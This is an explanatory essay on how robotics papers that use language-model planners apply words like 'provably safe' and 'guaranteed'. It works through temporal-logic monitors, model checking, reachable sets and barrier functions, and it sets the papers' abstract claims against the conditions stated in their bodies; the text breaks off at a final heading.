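# What "provably safe" and "guaranteed" mean in language-model robotics research

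## Language-model planners, temporal logic and two meanings of "safe"

A language-model planner turns an instruction in ordinary words into a sequence of robot actions, which other software carries out. If someone types "deliver the book to the bookshelf", the model writes a list of steps, and the robot walks, grasps the book and puts it down. Language models do this fairly well because they were trained on a lot of text about how people manage a household. But they are unreliable, because nothing in the way they generate text forces the next step to follow a rule. Researchers therefore put checks around the planner, and many papers on these checks call the resulting plans verified, guaranteed, certified or provably safe.

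When researchers call a robot's plan "provably safe", they have proved something about a model, meaning a simplified description of the robot and its surroundings, because nobody can prove a theorem about an actual kitchen with a person in it. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) use the phrase "provable guarantees" in this sense in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a tutorial from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology. The guarantees relate a model of the robot to a specification, the formula or formulas that the plan has to satisfy. They add that perfect models of the robot and its environment do not exist in practice.

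### From an instruction to a motion

The book instruction comes from *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), which tested it on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, in an indoor space with 23 objects and landmarks. The planner, OpenAI's GPT-4, wrote one action at a time, such as "walk to bedside_table" or "grab book". Each action calls a skill, a ready-made routine for navigating or handling objects. The skill works out a path or a grip and sends commands to the motors that move the legs and arm. The arm can come into contact with anything in its way, including a person.

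Researchers can add a check at almost any step in this chain. An expert can read the formal version of a rule before anyone relies on it. A program can reject a whole action list before the robot moves, or check each action as the planner proposes it. Later in the chain, software can filter the motion itself. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes systems that compute where a robot or car could end up and discard any action that might take it out of a safe region. Force limits apply later still, when the arm touches something.

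Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, sort such checks by whether they act during planning, while the robot's control policy generates an action, or during execution. They stress that evidence from one stage does not carry over to another: "A formally verified plan does not imply safe contact". In the book example, the line "grab book" does not include the robot's speed, its force or the position of a child's hand, so a check on the action list can catch only mistakes that show up in the names of actions and objects.

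### One household rule as a formula

To check a list of actions, a program must track what is true after each one. It does this with propositions, which are basic true-or-false statements such as "the robot is in the lab". What Tumova and colleagues call a labelling function assigns to each state of the robot the set of propositions that are true in that state. The program then represents a run only as the sequence of these sets, one for each state the robot passes through.

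Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about the order of things in such a sequence. It has the usual "not" (¬), "and" and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time. Three of them carry most of the weight in robotics:

- G φ, "always φ": φ holds at every point from now on.
- F φ, "eventually φ": φ holds now or at some later point.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every point before that.

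"Until" is the basic one. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ".

Yang and colleagues gave Spot ten rules to obey while it delivered the book. "Never pick up phone" becomes G ¬is_grabbed(phone). The rule that the robot must go to the television once it has put the book on the shelf combines two operators: G (is_on(book, shelf) → F agent_at(television)). A third rule reads "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book", and its formula is

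¬is_grabbed(book) W is_switchedon(coffee_machine)

The W is a "weak until". It works like U, except that the coffee machine may also stay off for ever, provided the robot never picks up the book. Here are two plans with the truth values that matter:

| Step | Plan A | Machine on? | Book in hand? | Plan B | Machine on? | Book in hand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | no | no | start | no | no |
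| 1 | walk to coffee machine | no | no | walk to bedside table | no | no |
| 2 | switch it on | yes | no | grab book | no | yes |
| 3 | walk to bedside table | yes | no | walk to coffee machine | no | yes |
| 4 | grab book | yes | yes | switch it on | yes | yes |

You can test a plan by hand by finding the first row in which the machine is on and checking the rows above it. In Plan A that is step 2, and the robot's hand is empty at steps 0 and 1, so the plan satisfies the formula. Plan B violates the formula because the robot holds the book from step 2, before the machine goes on at step 4.

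The choice between W and U affects which behaviour breaks a rule. A robot that never leaves its charging dock satisfies the coffee rule as written with W. It would violate the rule if U replaced W, because U requires that the coffee machine be switched on at some point. Elsewhere in the same paper, Yang and colleagues use U to translate "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", so a robot that ignores both the pie and the fish breaks that rule.

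Experts also get these formulas wrong. The example robot of Tumova and colleagues has to avoid an epoxy floor, but the printed formula contains ¬G epoxy, which means only that the robot is not always on the epoxy. A robot that crosses the floor regularly would satisfy it. They clearly meant G ¬epoxy, which means the robot is never on the epoxy. A valid proof that a robot satisfies the printed formula would not show that it avoids the floor. This is why Yang and colleagues, who use a language model to translate English rules into LTL, have a human expert confirm each formula before the robot has to obey it. They rely on earlier evidence that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one.

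### The same test by machine, before the run or during it

A program can do this test with an automaton, which is a finite set of states connected by arrows. The program follows the arrows as it reads the sequence of truth values. The coffee rule needs three states, called "waiting", "released" and "broken" here. The program starts in "waiting" and stays there while the machine is off and the robot's hand is empty. If the machine turns on, the program moves to "released" and stays there, because the rule can no longer be broken. If the robot takes the book while the machine is still off, the program moves to "broken" and stays there. Plan A ends in "released" and Plan B ends in "broken". The automata for W and U differ only in that a run ending in "waiting" passes under W and fails under U.

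An algorithm can build such an automaton for every LTL formula. The general construction is a little more complicated than the coffee example because LTL describes sequences that never end. It produces a Büchi automaton, which accepts an endless sequence if some run over it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, although Tumova and colleagues note that in practice it is usually much smaller. Yang and colleagues join all ten rules with "and" and turn the result into one automaton. Since their plans end, they check which state the automaton is in when the robot finishes.

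Plan checking runs a complete action list through the automaton before the robot moves, so it covers the whole plan, including every "eventually". But the check depends on predictions of what each action will do. If the switch on the coffee machine sticks, the kitchen will no longer match the plan that passed. Tumova and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which a program combines the automaton with a map of all the moves open to the robot and searches the combination for an acceptable path. In the simplest setting, where every action has one outcome, the search either produces a plan that satisfies the formula by construction or shows that no such plan exists in the model.

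A runtime monitor checks each proposed action against the specification and blocks those that would violate it. In Yang and colleagues' system, the monitor determines which automaton state the next action would lead to and blocks the action if no accepting state can be reached from there. It then returns an explanation to GPT-4, which proposes another action. In their log of the book task, GPT-4 proposed grabbing the book, and the monitor blocked the action because the coffee machine was off. GPT-4 then had the robot go to the machine, touch it, and return for the book. The monitor allowed the grab this time, so touching the machine evidently counted as switching it on.

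"Eventually" rules are hard for a monitor to enforce, because no single action violates a requirement to visit the television later. The monitor can enforce such a rule only by preventing the robot from stopping before it has complied. When GPT-4 declared the task finished once the book was on the shelf, the monitor did not let the robot stop. It blocked the robot from stopping again after the robot had put mail on the office table and gone to the television, because the robot still had to visit a statue.

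Monitoring replaces some prediction with observation, so it depends on the observation being correct. Yang and colleagues write that their monitor can detect every violation in advance if it has "perfect truth value functions and transition model". The simulator supplied the truth values in their simulated household, but a real robot has to get them from cameras and other sensors, either directly or through a stored record of where objects are. *Soteria* (2026), which concerns software agents that call tools and databases rather than robots, combines the two approaches. It verifies a plan first and then monitors its execution, so the agent can fall back on the verified plan after a call is blocked.

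### Two meanings of "safe"

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport brought the word "safety" into program proofs. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) defined a safety property as one which states "that something will not happen", and a liveness property as one which states that something must happen. In his opening example, one process puts messages into a buffer that can hold *b* of them, and another takes messages out. He proved that the number of messages in the buffer, *n*, satisfies 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b* at every moment of every possible execution, so the program never overfills the buffer or takes a message from an empty one.

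The "something" in this definition can be any event that the person writing the specification wants to rule out, whether or not it involves injury, damage or danger. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport recalls that he took the terms "safety" and "liveness" from Petri nets, a formalism for describing concurrent processes, in which "safety" already named one particular property of this type. He now describes safety as what a program may do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

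Robotics inherited this usage. "Never pick up phone" and the coffee rule are both safety properties in the full formal sense. But obeying the coffee rule, if anything, adds a hazard, because the robot leaves a hot appliance running while it carries a book away. Yang and colleagues list both rules under "safety constraints", along with a limit of three visits to the hallway. They also include the trips to the television and the statue, which are liveness requirements by Lamport's definition. In their paper, "safety constraint" therefore comes close to meaning any rule that the user wants the robot to follow.

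Engineers use "safe" in a different sense, to mean that the real machine operates with an acceptably low risk of harm to people and property. We call this physical safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment. What counts as tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values. Physical safety therefore comes in degrees, and it can change with who stands near the machine or with what society expects. The coffee formula does not represent the probability or severity of harm, or how much risk is tolerable.

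The same guide says that the general public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It calls this a misunderstanding, since every product carries some risk, and advises drafters to name the objective instead, writing "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". The *safety* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, adds that the word's meaning can change completely in compounds such as "safety belt" or "functional safety". Functional safety is the field of the standard IEC 61508, which deals with electronic control systems that people rely on to prevent injury. The entry does not list "safety property", but that compound would fit.

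A safety property in temporal logic can also concern physical safety. Tumova and colleagues mention the proposition "The robot is at a safe distance from a human", and a formula that requires it always to hold is such a property. Even then, a proof protects a person only if the sensors report the distance correctly, the robot can stop within the chosen distance, and the brakes work. Somebody has to measure these things on the machine. A robot can also be physically safe without a formal proof. For example, a small robot vacuum cleaner is presumably safe enough for most living rooms.

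### Four kinds of result

The papers' safety claims rest on four kinds of result. Kim and colleagues divide the evidence for such claims into formal, statistical and empirical. Splitting the formal kind in two is useful because a formula about a list of actions and a bound on where an arm can move concern different objects and fail for different reasons.

Measured results cause the most confusion because a rate of 100% looks like a proof. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), also on software agents, reports "perfect safety", meaning full conformance and no harm on its benchmarks. This is a count over test tasks. Yang and colleagues likewise report a safety rate, the share of test runs in which the robot never enters a state that the automaton forbids. By that definition, a run would count as safe even if Spot knocked somebody over while obeying all ten rules.

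Coverage is the probability that a set of predicted options contains the correct one. A technique called conformal prediction puts a lower bound on this probability. Such a bound falls into the category that Kim and colleagues call statistical evidence.

| Kind of result | What it amounts to | Words that papers use |
|---|---|---|
| Formula satisfied | The plan or recorded run, described in propositions, makes the specification true | "verifiable guarantees" in Yang and colleagues; "provable guarantees" and "correct-by-design" in Tumova and colleagues |
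| Motion bounded | In a model of how the robot moves, it stays inside a stated region | "provably safe bounds" in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* |
| Rate measured | In a stated share of test runs, the researchers counted no violation | "100% safety rate" in Yang and colleagues; "perfect safety" in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* |
| Coverage bounded | A set of predicted options contains the correct one with at least a stated probability | "statistical safety" and "confidence bound" in Kim and colleagues, for the wider class of probabilistic claims |

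## "Verified" and "provably safe" plans: a formula is satisfied

Papers that call a robot's plan verified or provably safe mostly rely on the same theorem, whether or not they state it. The theorem is that if the specification is right, the software correctly determines which propositions are true, and the model matches the world, no accepted plan violates the specification.

The coffee rule, with its three automaton states, illustrates the proof. Before each action the automaton is in the correct state, because the software has read every proposition correctly so far. The checker uses the model to predict what the action will change, and rejects the action if the change would lead to "broken". The model predicts correctly, so an accepted action never leads there. The same argument applies to each later action until the run ends. For an "eventually" rule, the checker also prevents the run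 from ending before the automaton reaches an accepting state.

So the mathematics is easy, and what the result tells you about a real robot depends on the conditions:

- The specification is right if the formula expresses what the person wanted. The proof works just as well for a wrong formula. As Kim and colleagues point out, a planner that receives a mistranslated instruction will faithfully pursue the wrong task.
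- The software reads the propositions correctly if, for example, is_grabbed(phone) is true exactly when the robot is holding the phone. A vision system that takes the phone for a remote control breaks this condition.
- The model matches the world if each action has the effects that the model predicts and nothing else changes the propositions in the meantime.

These conditions are easy to miss. Suppose a parent wants the robot to leave the kitchen knife alone while a child is in the room, and copies the form of the coffee rule: ¬is_grabbed(knife) W ¬in_room(child). The robot waits until the child leaves, and the automaton then moves permanently to "released". If the child comes back, the robot may pick up the knife while the child is there, and the run still satisfies the formula. The parent should have written G (in_room(child) → ¬is_grabbed(knife)). But the child can break this rule by walking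 in while the robot is holding the knife. A monitor that only blocks the robot's actions can't prevent this, and a model in which only the robot changes anything won't predict it.

### How the Safety Chip blocks an action

Yang and colleagues at Brown University built a system for the book task and called it the Safety Chip because a user can plug it into an existing planner. It starts with a sentence such as "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book".

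GPT-4 first picks out the phrases that refer to things, here "coffee machine" and "book". The software matches each phrase to the most similar entry in a database of objects. GPT-4 then takes the sentence with letters in place of the objects, something like "you have to turn on A before picking up B", and translates it into a formula. Its prompt for this step includes about twenty worked examples. The software then puts the objects back into the formula.

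One of those examples reverses the order of the two actions. The English sentence is "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A", but the formula beside it, ¬is_grabbed(A) W agent_at(B), means that the robot may not pick up A until it has been to B. To pick up A, a robot that obeyed the formula would first have to go to B without it, which the sentence forbids. The example shows why Yang and colleagues need an expert to check each formula, though it doesn't show that any formula in the experiments was wrong.

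When the monitor later blocks an action such as "grab book", GPT-4 would probably propose something similar if its prompt stayed the same. So the software sends GPT-4 a separate request with the rules in English, the blocked action, and the truth values before and after it, and asks why the action broke the rules. The software adds the answer to the planner's prompt as an error message, and the planner tries again. Yang and colleagues use the automaton to detect violations because they consider language models too unreliable for that task.

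Most of the other rules, like the coffee rule, have little to do with harm. In the log of the book task, the monitor blocks the robot's first step, a walk to the bedside table, because another "safety constraint" requires it to visit the bookshelf first. The rule language has seven predicates, for where the robot is and whether an object is switched on, open, grabbed, touched, on something or in something. An expert could use them to write a rule that prevents an injury, such as a rule about a stove, but the predicates can't express how fast the arm moves or how close it comes to somebody's face.

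Whether a satisfied formula matches what physically happened can also depend on how the software interprets a proposition. The software counted touching the coffee machine as switching it on, even though "touched" and "switched on" are separate predicates. A touch is enough to switch on some machines, but with others the formula would be satisfied in the software while the machine stayed off.

### What the Safety Chip's 100% measures

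Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with one to five rules per task. In the "Four Room" tests, every rule concerned the order or number of visits to rooms. The "Mobile Manipulation" tests added rules about objects. To isolate the effect of the rules, they gave the planner a worked example with the correct actions for the task and made sure every task was possible under its rules.

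They then ran two tasks on Spot, twice each, with up to ten rules. The figures below are percentages. "Success" means the robot completed the task, and "safety" is the safety rate.

| System | Four Room: success / safety | Mobile Manipulation: success / safety | Spot: success / safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 90 / 38 | 94 / 30 | – |
| Planner with the rules in its prompt | 100 / 56 | 100 / 56 | 98 / 34 |
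| Same, with English reworded by experts | 100 / 54 | 96 / 62 | – |
| Code as Policies, a planner that writes programs | – | – | 53 / 55 |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 76 / 84 | 88 / 94 | – |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 98 / 100 |

The comparison with the prompt-only planner is good evidence that the monitor is useful. Telling GPT-4 the rules had limited benefit, and on Spot its safety rate fell to 0% when there were more than five rules. With the Safety Chip, the robot completed 98% of its tasks, so the 100% safety rate didn't come from keeping it idle. In three further tests where the rules contradicted the task, the system abandoned the task without breaking a rule, while the other two planners went ahead with it.

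But the 100% safety rate is close to what the theorem already predicts. In VirtualHome, the experts had checked the formulas, the simulator supplied the truth values, and the monitor blocked actions that would lower the rate. A lower figure would have pointed to a bug or to an action with an unexpected effect. On Spot, Yang and colleagues gave the planners access to the states of objects, and assumed that the checked formulas contained no mistranslations and that there were no mechanical failures. They said they did this to test planning under complex rules. They list using neural networks to determine truth values as future work.

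The row with unchecked formulas is more informative because it shows what happens when one condition fails. With the same planner, monitor and simulator, the safety rate fell to 84% and 94%. These runs were presumably scored against the corrected formulas, since they would always satisfy the wrong formulas that the monitor enforced. So in the Four Room tests, about one run in six broke a rule even though every step had passed a formal monitor.

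The guarantee therefore depends on the expert, who can also make mistakes. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can judge specifications in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that also handles numbers and clock times. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a formula, and asked whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win the game without running into an opponent. Participants chose from three answers and were right 45% of the time on average. They did well when the formula was sound, but were wrong more often than right when it allowed a losing plan. That mistake is the more dangerous one because it means approving a bad specification. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to be overconfident.

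The 45% figure may not apply to the Safety Chip's experts, whose formulas were mostly shorter and who only had to compare each one with an English sentence. Siu and colleagues also report that people tended to do well at translating LTL into English in an earlier study, which Yang and colleagues rely on. But the question in the capture-the-flag game is closer to what a robot's owner wants to know. An expert can confirm that the coffee formula matches the coffee sentence without considering whether anyone who obeys the sentence will be safe.

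Yang and colleagues state both the promise and its main condition in their method section. In the overview, they promise "verifiable guarantees that safety constraints will not be violated". Three subsections later, where they explain the new prompt, they give the condition of "perfect truth value functions and transition model". The two statements are on the same page in the version published at ICRA 2024, a large robotics conference.

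### "All possible scenarios" over true and false

Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), a different group, based at the University of Texas at Austin, make a stronger claim in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*. They write that their method ensures that a plan satisfies its specifications "in all possible scenarios, including all the edge cases". A language model writes each plan as a whole program with loops and branches. The program uses ready-made sensing functions, which return true or false, and execution functions, which make the robot act.

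Their software converts each program into an automaton and hands it to a model checker, a tool that searches every possible run of an automaton for a violation. In one demonstration, the program had to steer a small outdoor robot through a right turn under the rule

G (pedestrian → X ¬publish_velocity)

The X means "at the next step", so whenever the robot sees a pedestrian, it must not send a velocity command at the next step. GPT-4o-mini wrote two programs. The first stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without checking again, and the model checker found a run that violates the formula, in which a second pedestrian arrives after the stop. The second program passed the check. When Yang, Ward and colleagues ran both programs on the robot, the first sent a velocity command with a pedestrian in view.

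"All" covers every combination of values that the sensing functions can return, in every order. With *n* such functions there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the model allows any combination to follow any other at each step. The outdoor robot has one sensing function, pedestrian_observed(), so the model of its outside world has only two states, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and four transitions.

A real strength of the proof is that it needs no assumption about how pedestrians behave, because the model includes runs in which they appear and vanish at every step. A tester on a street could easily miss the second pedestrian. But if someone stands in front of the robot and pedestrian_observed() returns "false", the model treats the road as empty. The robot may then drive forward, and the run still satisfies the formula. Yang, Ward and colleagues write that verification lets them catch all the edge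 cases that may violate the specification "without empirical study". That is fair for the branches of the program, but finding out how often the camera misses a person at dusk still requires measurement.

The formula also restricts the robot's commands rather than its motion. Whether the robot has actually stopped depends on its brakes and speed, which the model does not include.

As with the coffee machine, some of the "safety specifications" have little to do with danger. A second robot, which has to fetch a backpack, is allowed to ask for help only when both a person and the backpack are in the room. The model checker found a program that could keep asking after somebody had taken the backpack away, which is a real programming error but would at worst lead to a pointless question.

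Another rule looks like a misprint with more serious consequences:

G (¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬stop_sign) → X ¬stop)

The ∨ means "or". The part before the arrow is true when there is a stop sign but no pedestrian or car, so the rule forbids the robot to stop at a stop sign when the road is clear. The intended rule was probably that the robot shouldn't stop without a reason, which requires removing the "¬" before "stop_sign". A model checker would correctly verify a program that drives through every stop sign when the road is clear, because that program satisfies the formula.

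### Joining verified plans

Yang, Ward and colleagues also prove a theorem about longer tasks. They argue that if two plans each satisfy a safety property, running one after the other satisfies it too, so nobody has to verify the combined plan. They write in the abstract that this "ensures the safety of complex, multi-component plans".

Although the abstract doesn't mention it, the theorem assumes that the step from the last state of one plan to the first state of the next does not itself cause a violation. For example, one plan might end just as the robot sees a pedestrian, and the next might begin with a velocity command. Each plan satisfies the pedestrian rule on its own, but running one after the other breaks it.

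Even with this condition, the theorem as they state it fails for rules that involve counting. Take the Safety Chip's rule that the robot may visit the hallway at most three times, which is a safety property by their definition. Suppose two plans each visit the hallway twice, and both start and end in the kitchen. Each plan satisfies the rule. The step between them stays in the kitchen, so it adds no visit and the condition also holds. But the combined plan visits the hallway four times. The proof assumes that the second part can't contain a violation because the second plan was verified, but the count carries over from the first plan.

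All the rules in the paper's experiments concern a single moment or two neighbouring steps. The argument is sound for such rules, so the mistake doesn't undermine the demonstrations. But it matters to anyone who relies on the abstract and joins verified plans under another kind of rule.

To make the language model write better programs, the researchers trained it further on 100 programs that had passed the check. The share of its programs that satisfied the rules then rose by an average of 30 percentage points on other robots and tasks. This saves time, but the guarantee still comes from checking each program.

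### A plan is "unsafe" when a block is in the way

*SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check while a reasoning model is still writing the long chain of thought that comes before its answer. Such a model can produce a good plan partway through and then abandon it. On one set of lift-scheduling puzzles, the largest model tested had already produced a correct plan in 84% of the cases in which its final answer was wrong.

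The software detects words like "wait" and "alternatively" in the model's reasoning. At each one, it pauses the model, prompts it to write down the plan implied by its reasoning so far, and passes that plan to a verifier. If the plan is correct and complete, the software stops the model and returns the plan. If the plan is correct but incomplete, the model continues reasoning. If the plan contains an error, the software adds the verifier's diagnosis to the chain of thought, and after three repeats of the same error it prompts the model to reconsider its whole approach.

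The verifier labels a plan UNSAFE if it contains an error. The test problems are written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, which specifies what must be true before each action (its preconditions) and what the action changes. Xu, Fan and colleagues explain that in these problems UNSAFE mostly means that a precondition fails. For example, the model may try to move a block while another block is still on top of it. An unsafe plan in this sense is one the robot can't carry out, and usually nothing would happen if it tried. A plan to drop a block on someone's foot would still count as safe if the robot was holding the block, because the precondition would be met.

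Xu and colleagues tested three sizes of model on 500 such problems. With the method, the middle-sized model found a valid plan for 78.2% of them, up from 54.8%. With the method and further rounds of correction after the model had finished, the largest model reached 98.4%. For the other 1.6%, the system produced no plan that passed. These failures don't violate the guarantee, because a careful user would not run the robot without a passing plan. Xu and colleagues also report that Fast Downward, a conventional planning program without a language model, solved all 500, and they argue that language models are more useful where no such program is available.

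They are also unusually clear about what the verifier covers. They write that any guarantee is relative to the supplied task specification and assumes that the verifier works correctly. It does not cover errors in linking the task to the real scene, omissions in the model, or failures of perception and physical execution. They add that using a method like the Safety Chip to obtain the specification from ordinary language would weaken the guarantee, because the translation could be wrong.

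Their own demonstration with a robot arm shows why these exclusions matter. A vision-language model describes which block is on which in a picture, and the verifier checks the plan against that description. If the description is wrong, the arm will carry out a plan that was verified for a different arrangement of blocks.

### Do readers already know the conditions?

Researchers who write "guarantee" in such papers have a good defence, because specialists know that all theorems have conditions and are unlikely to take a satisfied formula for a promise that nobody will be hurt. In formal methods, "the plan is guaranteed to satisfy the specification" is the normal way to report such a result, and nobody in the field takes it to cover the camera. Kim and colleagues warn that a formally valid plan can still miss what the user means by safety if assumptions about the surroundings are wrong. *When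 the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for robots and other machines, lists formal checks as one of six ways to judge such a program and collects the known failures of each. Xu and colleagues' remark about the Safety Chip shows that they know a guarantee is only as good as its specification.

The defence works less well for people who read only the abstract. The table compares claims in the abstracts with conditions that appear only in the body of the papers. It includes one more system, from *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025). In this system, a language model writes the LTL formula for a driving task, and a program then checks that every run satisfying the formula also obeys a set of "safety restrictions". In the paper's main example, the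 restriction concerns the order of turns on a route.

| Paper | Claim in the abstract | Condition found only in the body |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (Safety Chip) | The system "strictly adheres to the safety constraints" | Truth values and transition model are perfect |
| Yang, Ward and colleagues | The proof "ensures the safety of complex, multi-component plans" | The step between two plans causes no violation |
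| Li, Tian and Zhong | The system "effectively guarantees safety-compliance" | Someone has already defined the restrictions well |
| Xu and colleagues | The method "improves planning success" | The guarantee excludes perception, physical execution and errors in the specification |

None of the four abstracts includes the condition that the software must interpret the robot's surroundings correctly, which a person standing next to the robot would care about most. The first three do mention constraints, specifications or restrictions, so a careful reader can work out that "safe" means obeying some stated rules. Xu and colleagues use "safe" in their title but don't promise a guarantee in their abstract, so they have little to qualify.

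Yang and colleagues also invite a broader reading when they imagine, in their introduction, a robot that does housekeeping in a nursing home or delivers drugs in a hospital. People there ask "is this robot safe?", and the ideal answer would be a safety chip. Those people are asking about physical safety, and they are not specialists in temporal logic. However, Yang and colleagues state that meeting the industrial standard they cite is beyond the paper's scope. On their project page, they repeat the abstract and the 100% safety rate and mention that experts had verified the formulas, but they leave out the condition about truth values and the transition model.

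Lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving it out. In the paper, that condition takes up ten words.

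## "Guaranteed" motion: reachable sets and barrier functions

The model behind the pedestrian rule leaves out the robot's speed and brakes. Other researchers model both and prove that the robot stays out of some region of space. Their guarantees come closer to physical safety than a satisfied formula does, but they depend on measured values such as deceleration or delay.

### Can the robot still stop?

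Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s towards a person who is standing still. Its brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second, and 0.1 s passes between detecting the person and the brakes taking effect. With speed *v*, deceleration *a* and delay *t*, the stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 1 × 0.1 + 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 m

If the software reacts when the person is 0.40 m away, the robot stops 5 cm short.

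If the delay is actually 0.3 s, the robot needs 0.55 m to stop. It covers 0.30 m before the brakes take effect, slows down over the remaining 0.10 m, and hits the person at about 0.77 m/s. The calculation for 0.1 s is still correct, but it applies to a robot with faster sensing.

A reachable set extends this calculation to many possibilities. It contains every state (position, heading and so on) that the robot could be in at a given time, for a stated range of starting states, commands and errors. For speeds up to 1.1 m/s and delays up to 0.3 s, the possible stopping points extend to 0.63 m. Exact reachable sets are usually hard to compute, so programs compute a larger set that contains the exact one. If the larger set doesn't touch an obstacle, the robot won't either, although this check may also rule out some safe paths.

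### Reachable sets for a robot that GPT-4o steers

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a language model that steers a robot directly. GPT-4o receives the robot's position, its distance readings and the distance to the goal, and outputs the next few speeds and turning rates. The software computes a reachable set for each step. If any set touches an obstacle, the software adjusts the commands, and if that fails, the robot uses the last plan that passed.

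The proof works by induction. The robot starts in a safe state, where it can stay. Every plan that passes must end with a stop, so at each later step the robot has either a new safe plan or an old one that still brings it to a halt.

Hafez and colleagues record 600 steps of noisy driving in an empty environment and fit a linear approximation to the data, instead of writing down equations for how the robot moves. The software then enlarges the predicted set to allow for noise, for the mismatch between the approximation and the recording, and for whatever the robot might do between recorded points. The last allowance depends on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how sharply the outcome can change when the state or command changes, and on the largest gap between any possible situation and the nearest recorded one.

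In the abstract, they promise "rigorous safety guarantees" without explicit analytical models. That is accurate, but the guarantees depend on the recording instead. They estimate the Lipschitz constant from the recording, and the robot may be capable of sharper changes than it made in those 600 steps. They also assume that they have enough data and that the bounds still hold when the robot is working. Bounds computed from a recording made on a dry floor would not cover the braking distance on a wet one.

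The theorem also assumes that obstacles stay still and that the robot senses all of them instantly. In the braking example, the delay would be zero and the person would never move. Hafez and colleagues point out that when sensing is limited, one can use the robot's top speed and braking distance to calculate how early it must detect an obstacle. In their conclusion, they nevertheless refer to safe operation in "dynamic and unpredictable environments".

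They tested the system on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, at up to 0.5 m/s. The robot had no collisions, and the safety computation took between 0.04 and 0.22 s per time step, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan. They then had a JetRacer, a small model car, drive around boxes to a target while ten motion-capture cameras tracked it. The car avoided the boxes, but they don't report how many runs it made. The cameras gave it much more accurate position data than it would have in a house.

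### Barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the look ahead with a test of the present moment. It is a function *h* of the robot's state that is zero or positive in the permitted region and negative outside it. The robot may use only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So *h* may fall quickly while it is large, must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and may not fall at all once it gets there. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard theorem: under some smoothness conditions, if a suitable command always exists and the controller always chooses one, a robot that starts in the region never leaves it.

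In the braking example without the delay, *h* can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, *d* − *v*²/2*a*, where *d* is the distance to the person. Full braking keeps *h* constant, because the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the robot approaches. A suitable command therefore always exists. With α(*h*) = *h*, a robot moving at 1 m/s has these options:

| Distance to person | *h* | Permitted commands |
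|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m | 1.00 m | Keep the speed or brake |
| 0.75 m | 0.50 m | Brake by at least 1 m/s² |
| 0.25 m | 0 | Brake by the full 2 m/s² |

The planner can output any command. If the command would make *h* fall too fast, a filter changes it as little as possible to satisfy this condition.

Ames and colleagues take their notion of safety from Lamport, so "safe" again means staying within whatever region someone has specified. They acknowledge that noise and modelling errors can push a system out of the region, but say the condition then drives it back. The robot in the example couldn't return this way while moving at 1 m/s, because when *h* is negative the condition would require stronger braking than the robot can produce.

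*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a filter to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. The software, AEGIS, picks out the most critical obstacle and fits ellipsoids around it and the gripper. A theorem guarantees that the gripper won't hit the obstacle if AEGIS has identified the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids really enclose both objects. In simulation, the filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 18.7% to 77.9% when the arm could only shift the gripper, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when the arm could also rotate it.

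This is a large improvement, but it falls far short of the "mathematically proven strict safety guarantees" in Hu and colleagues' introduction. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to faulty perception, and some to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't protect. Before fitting the ellipsoid, the software also discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre. If those points belong to the handle of a cup, the theorem's condition fails. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports that a later method, which applies the barrier condition while the network is still generating the movement, avoided collisions in 82.81% of runs on the same benchmark.

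*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS to the wrist and forearm and to moving obstacles. The software updates the obstacle's position every quarter of a second. The obstacles in the simulated tests moved at 5 cm/s, so they shifted by little more than a centimetre between updates, but a hand moving at 1 m/s would shift by 25 cm. If no command satisfies all the conditions, the software carries out the original command. Agarwal lists these gaps and calls the reduction in collisions "an empirical result". In tests on a physical arm, the arm made contact with the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

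### FEARL verifies a small network

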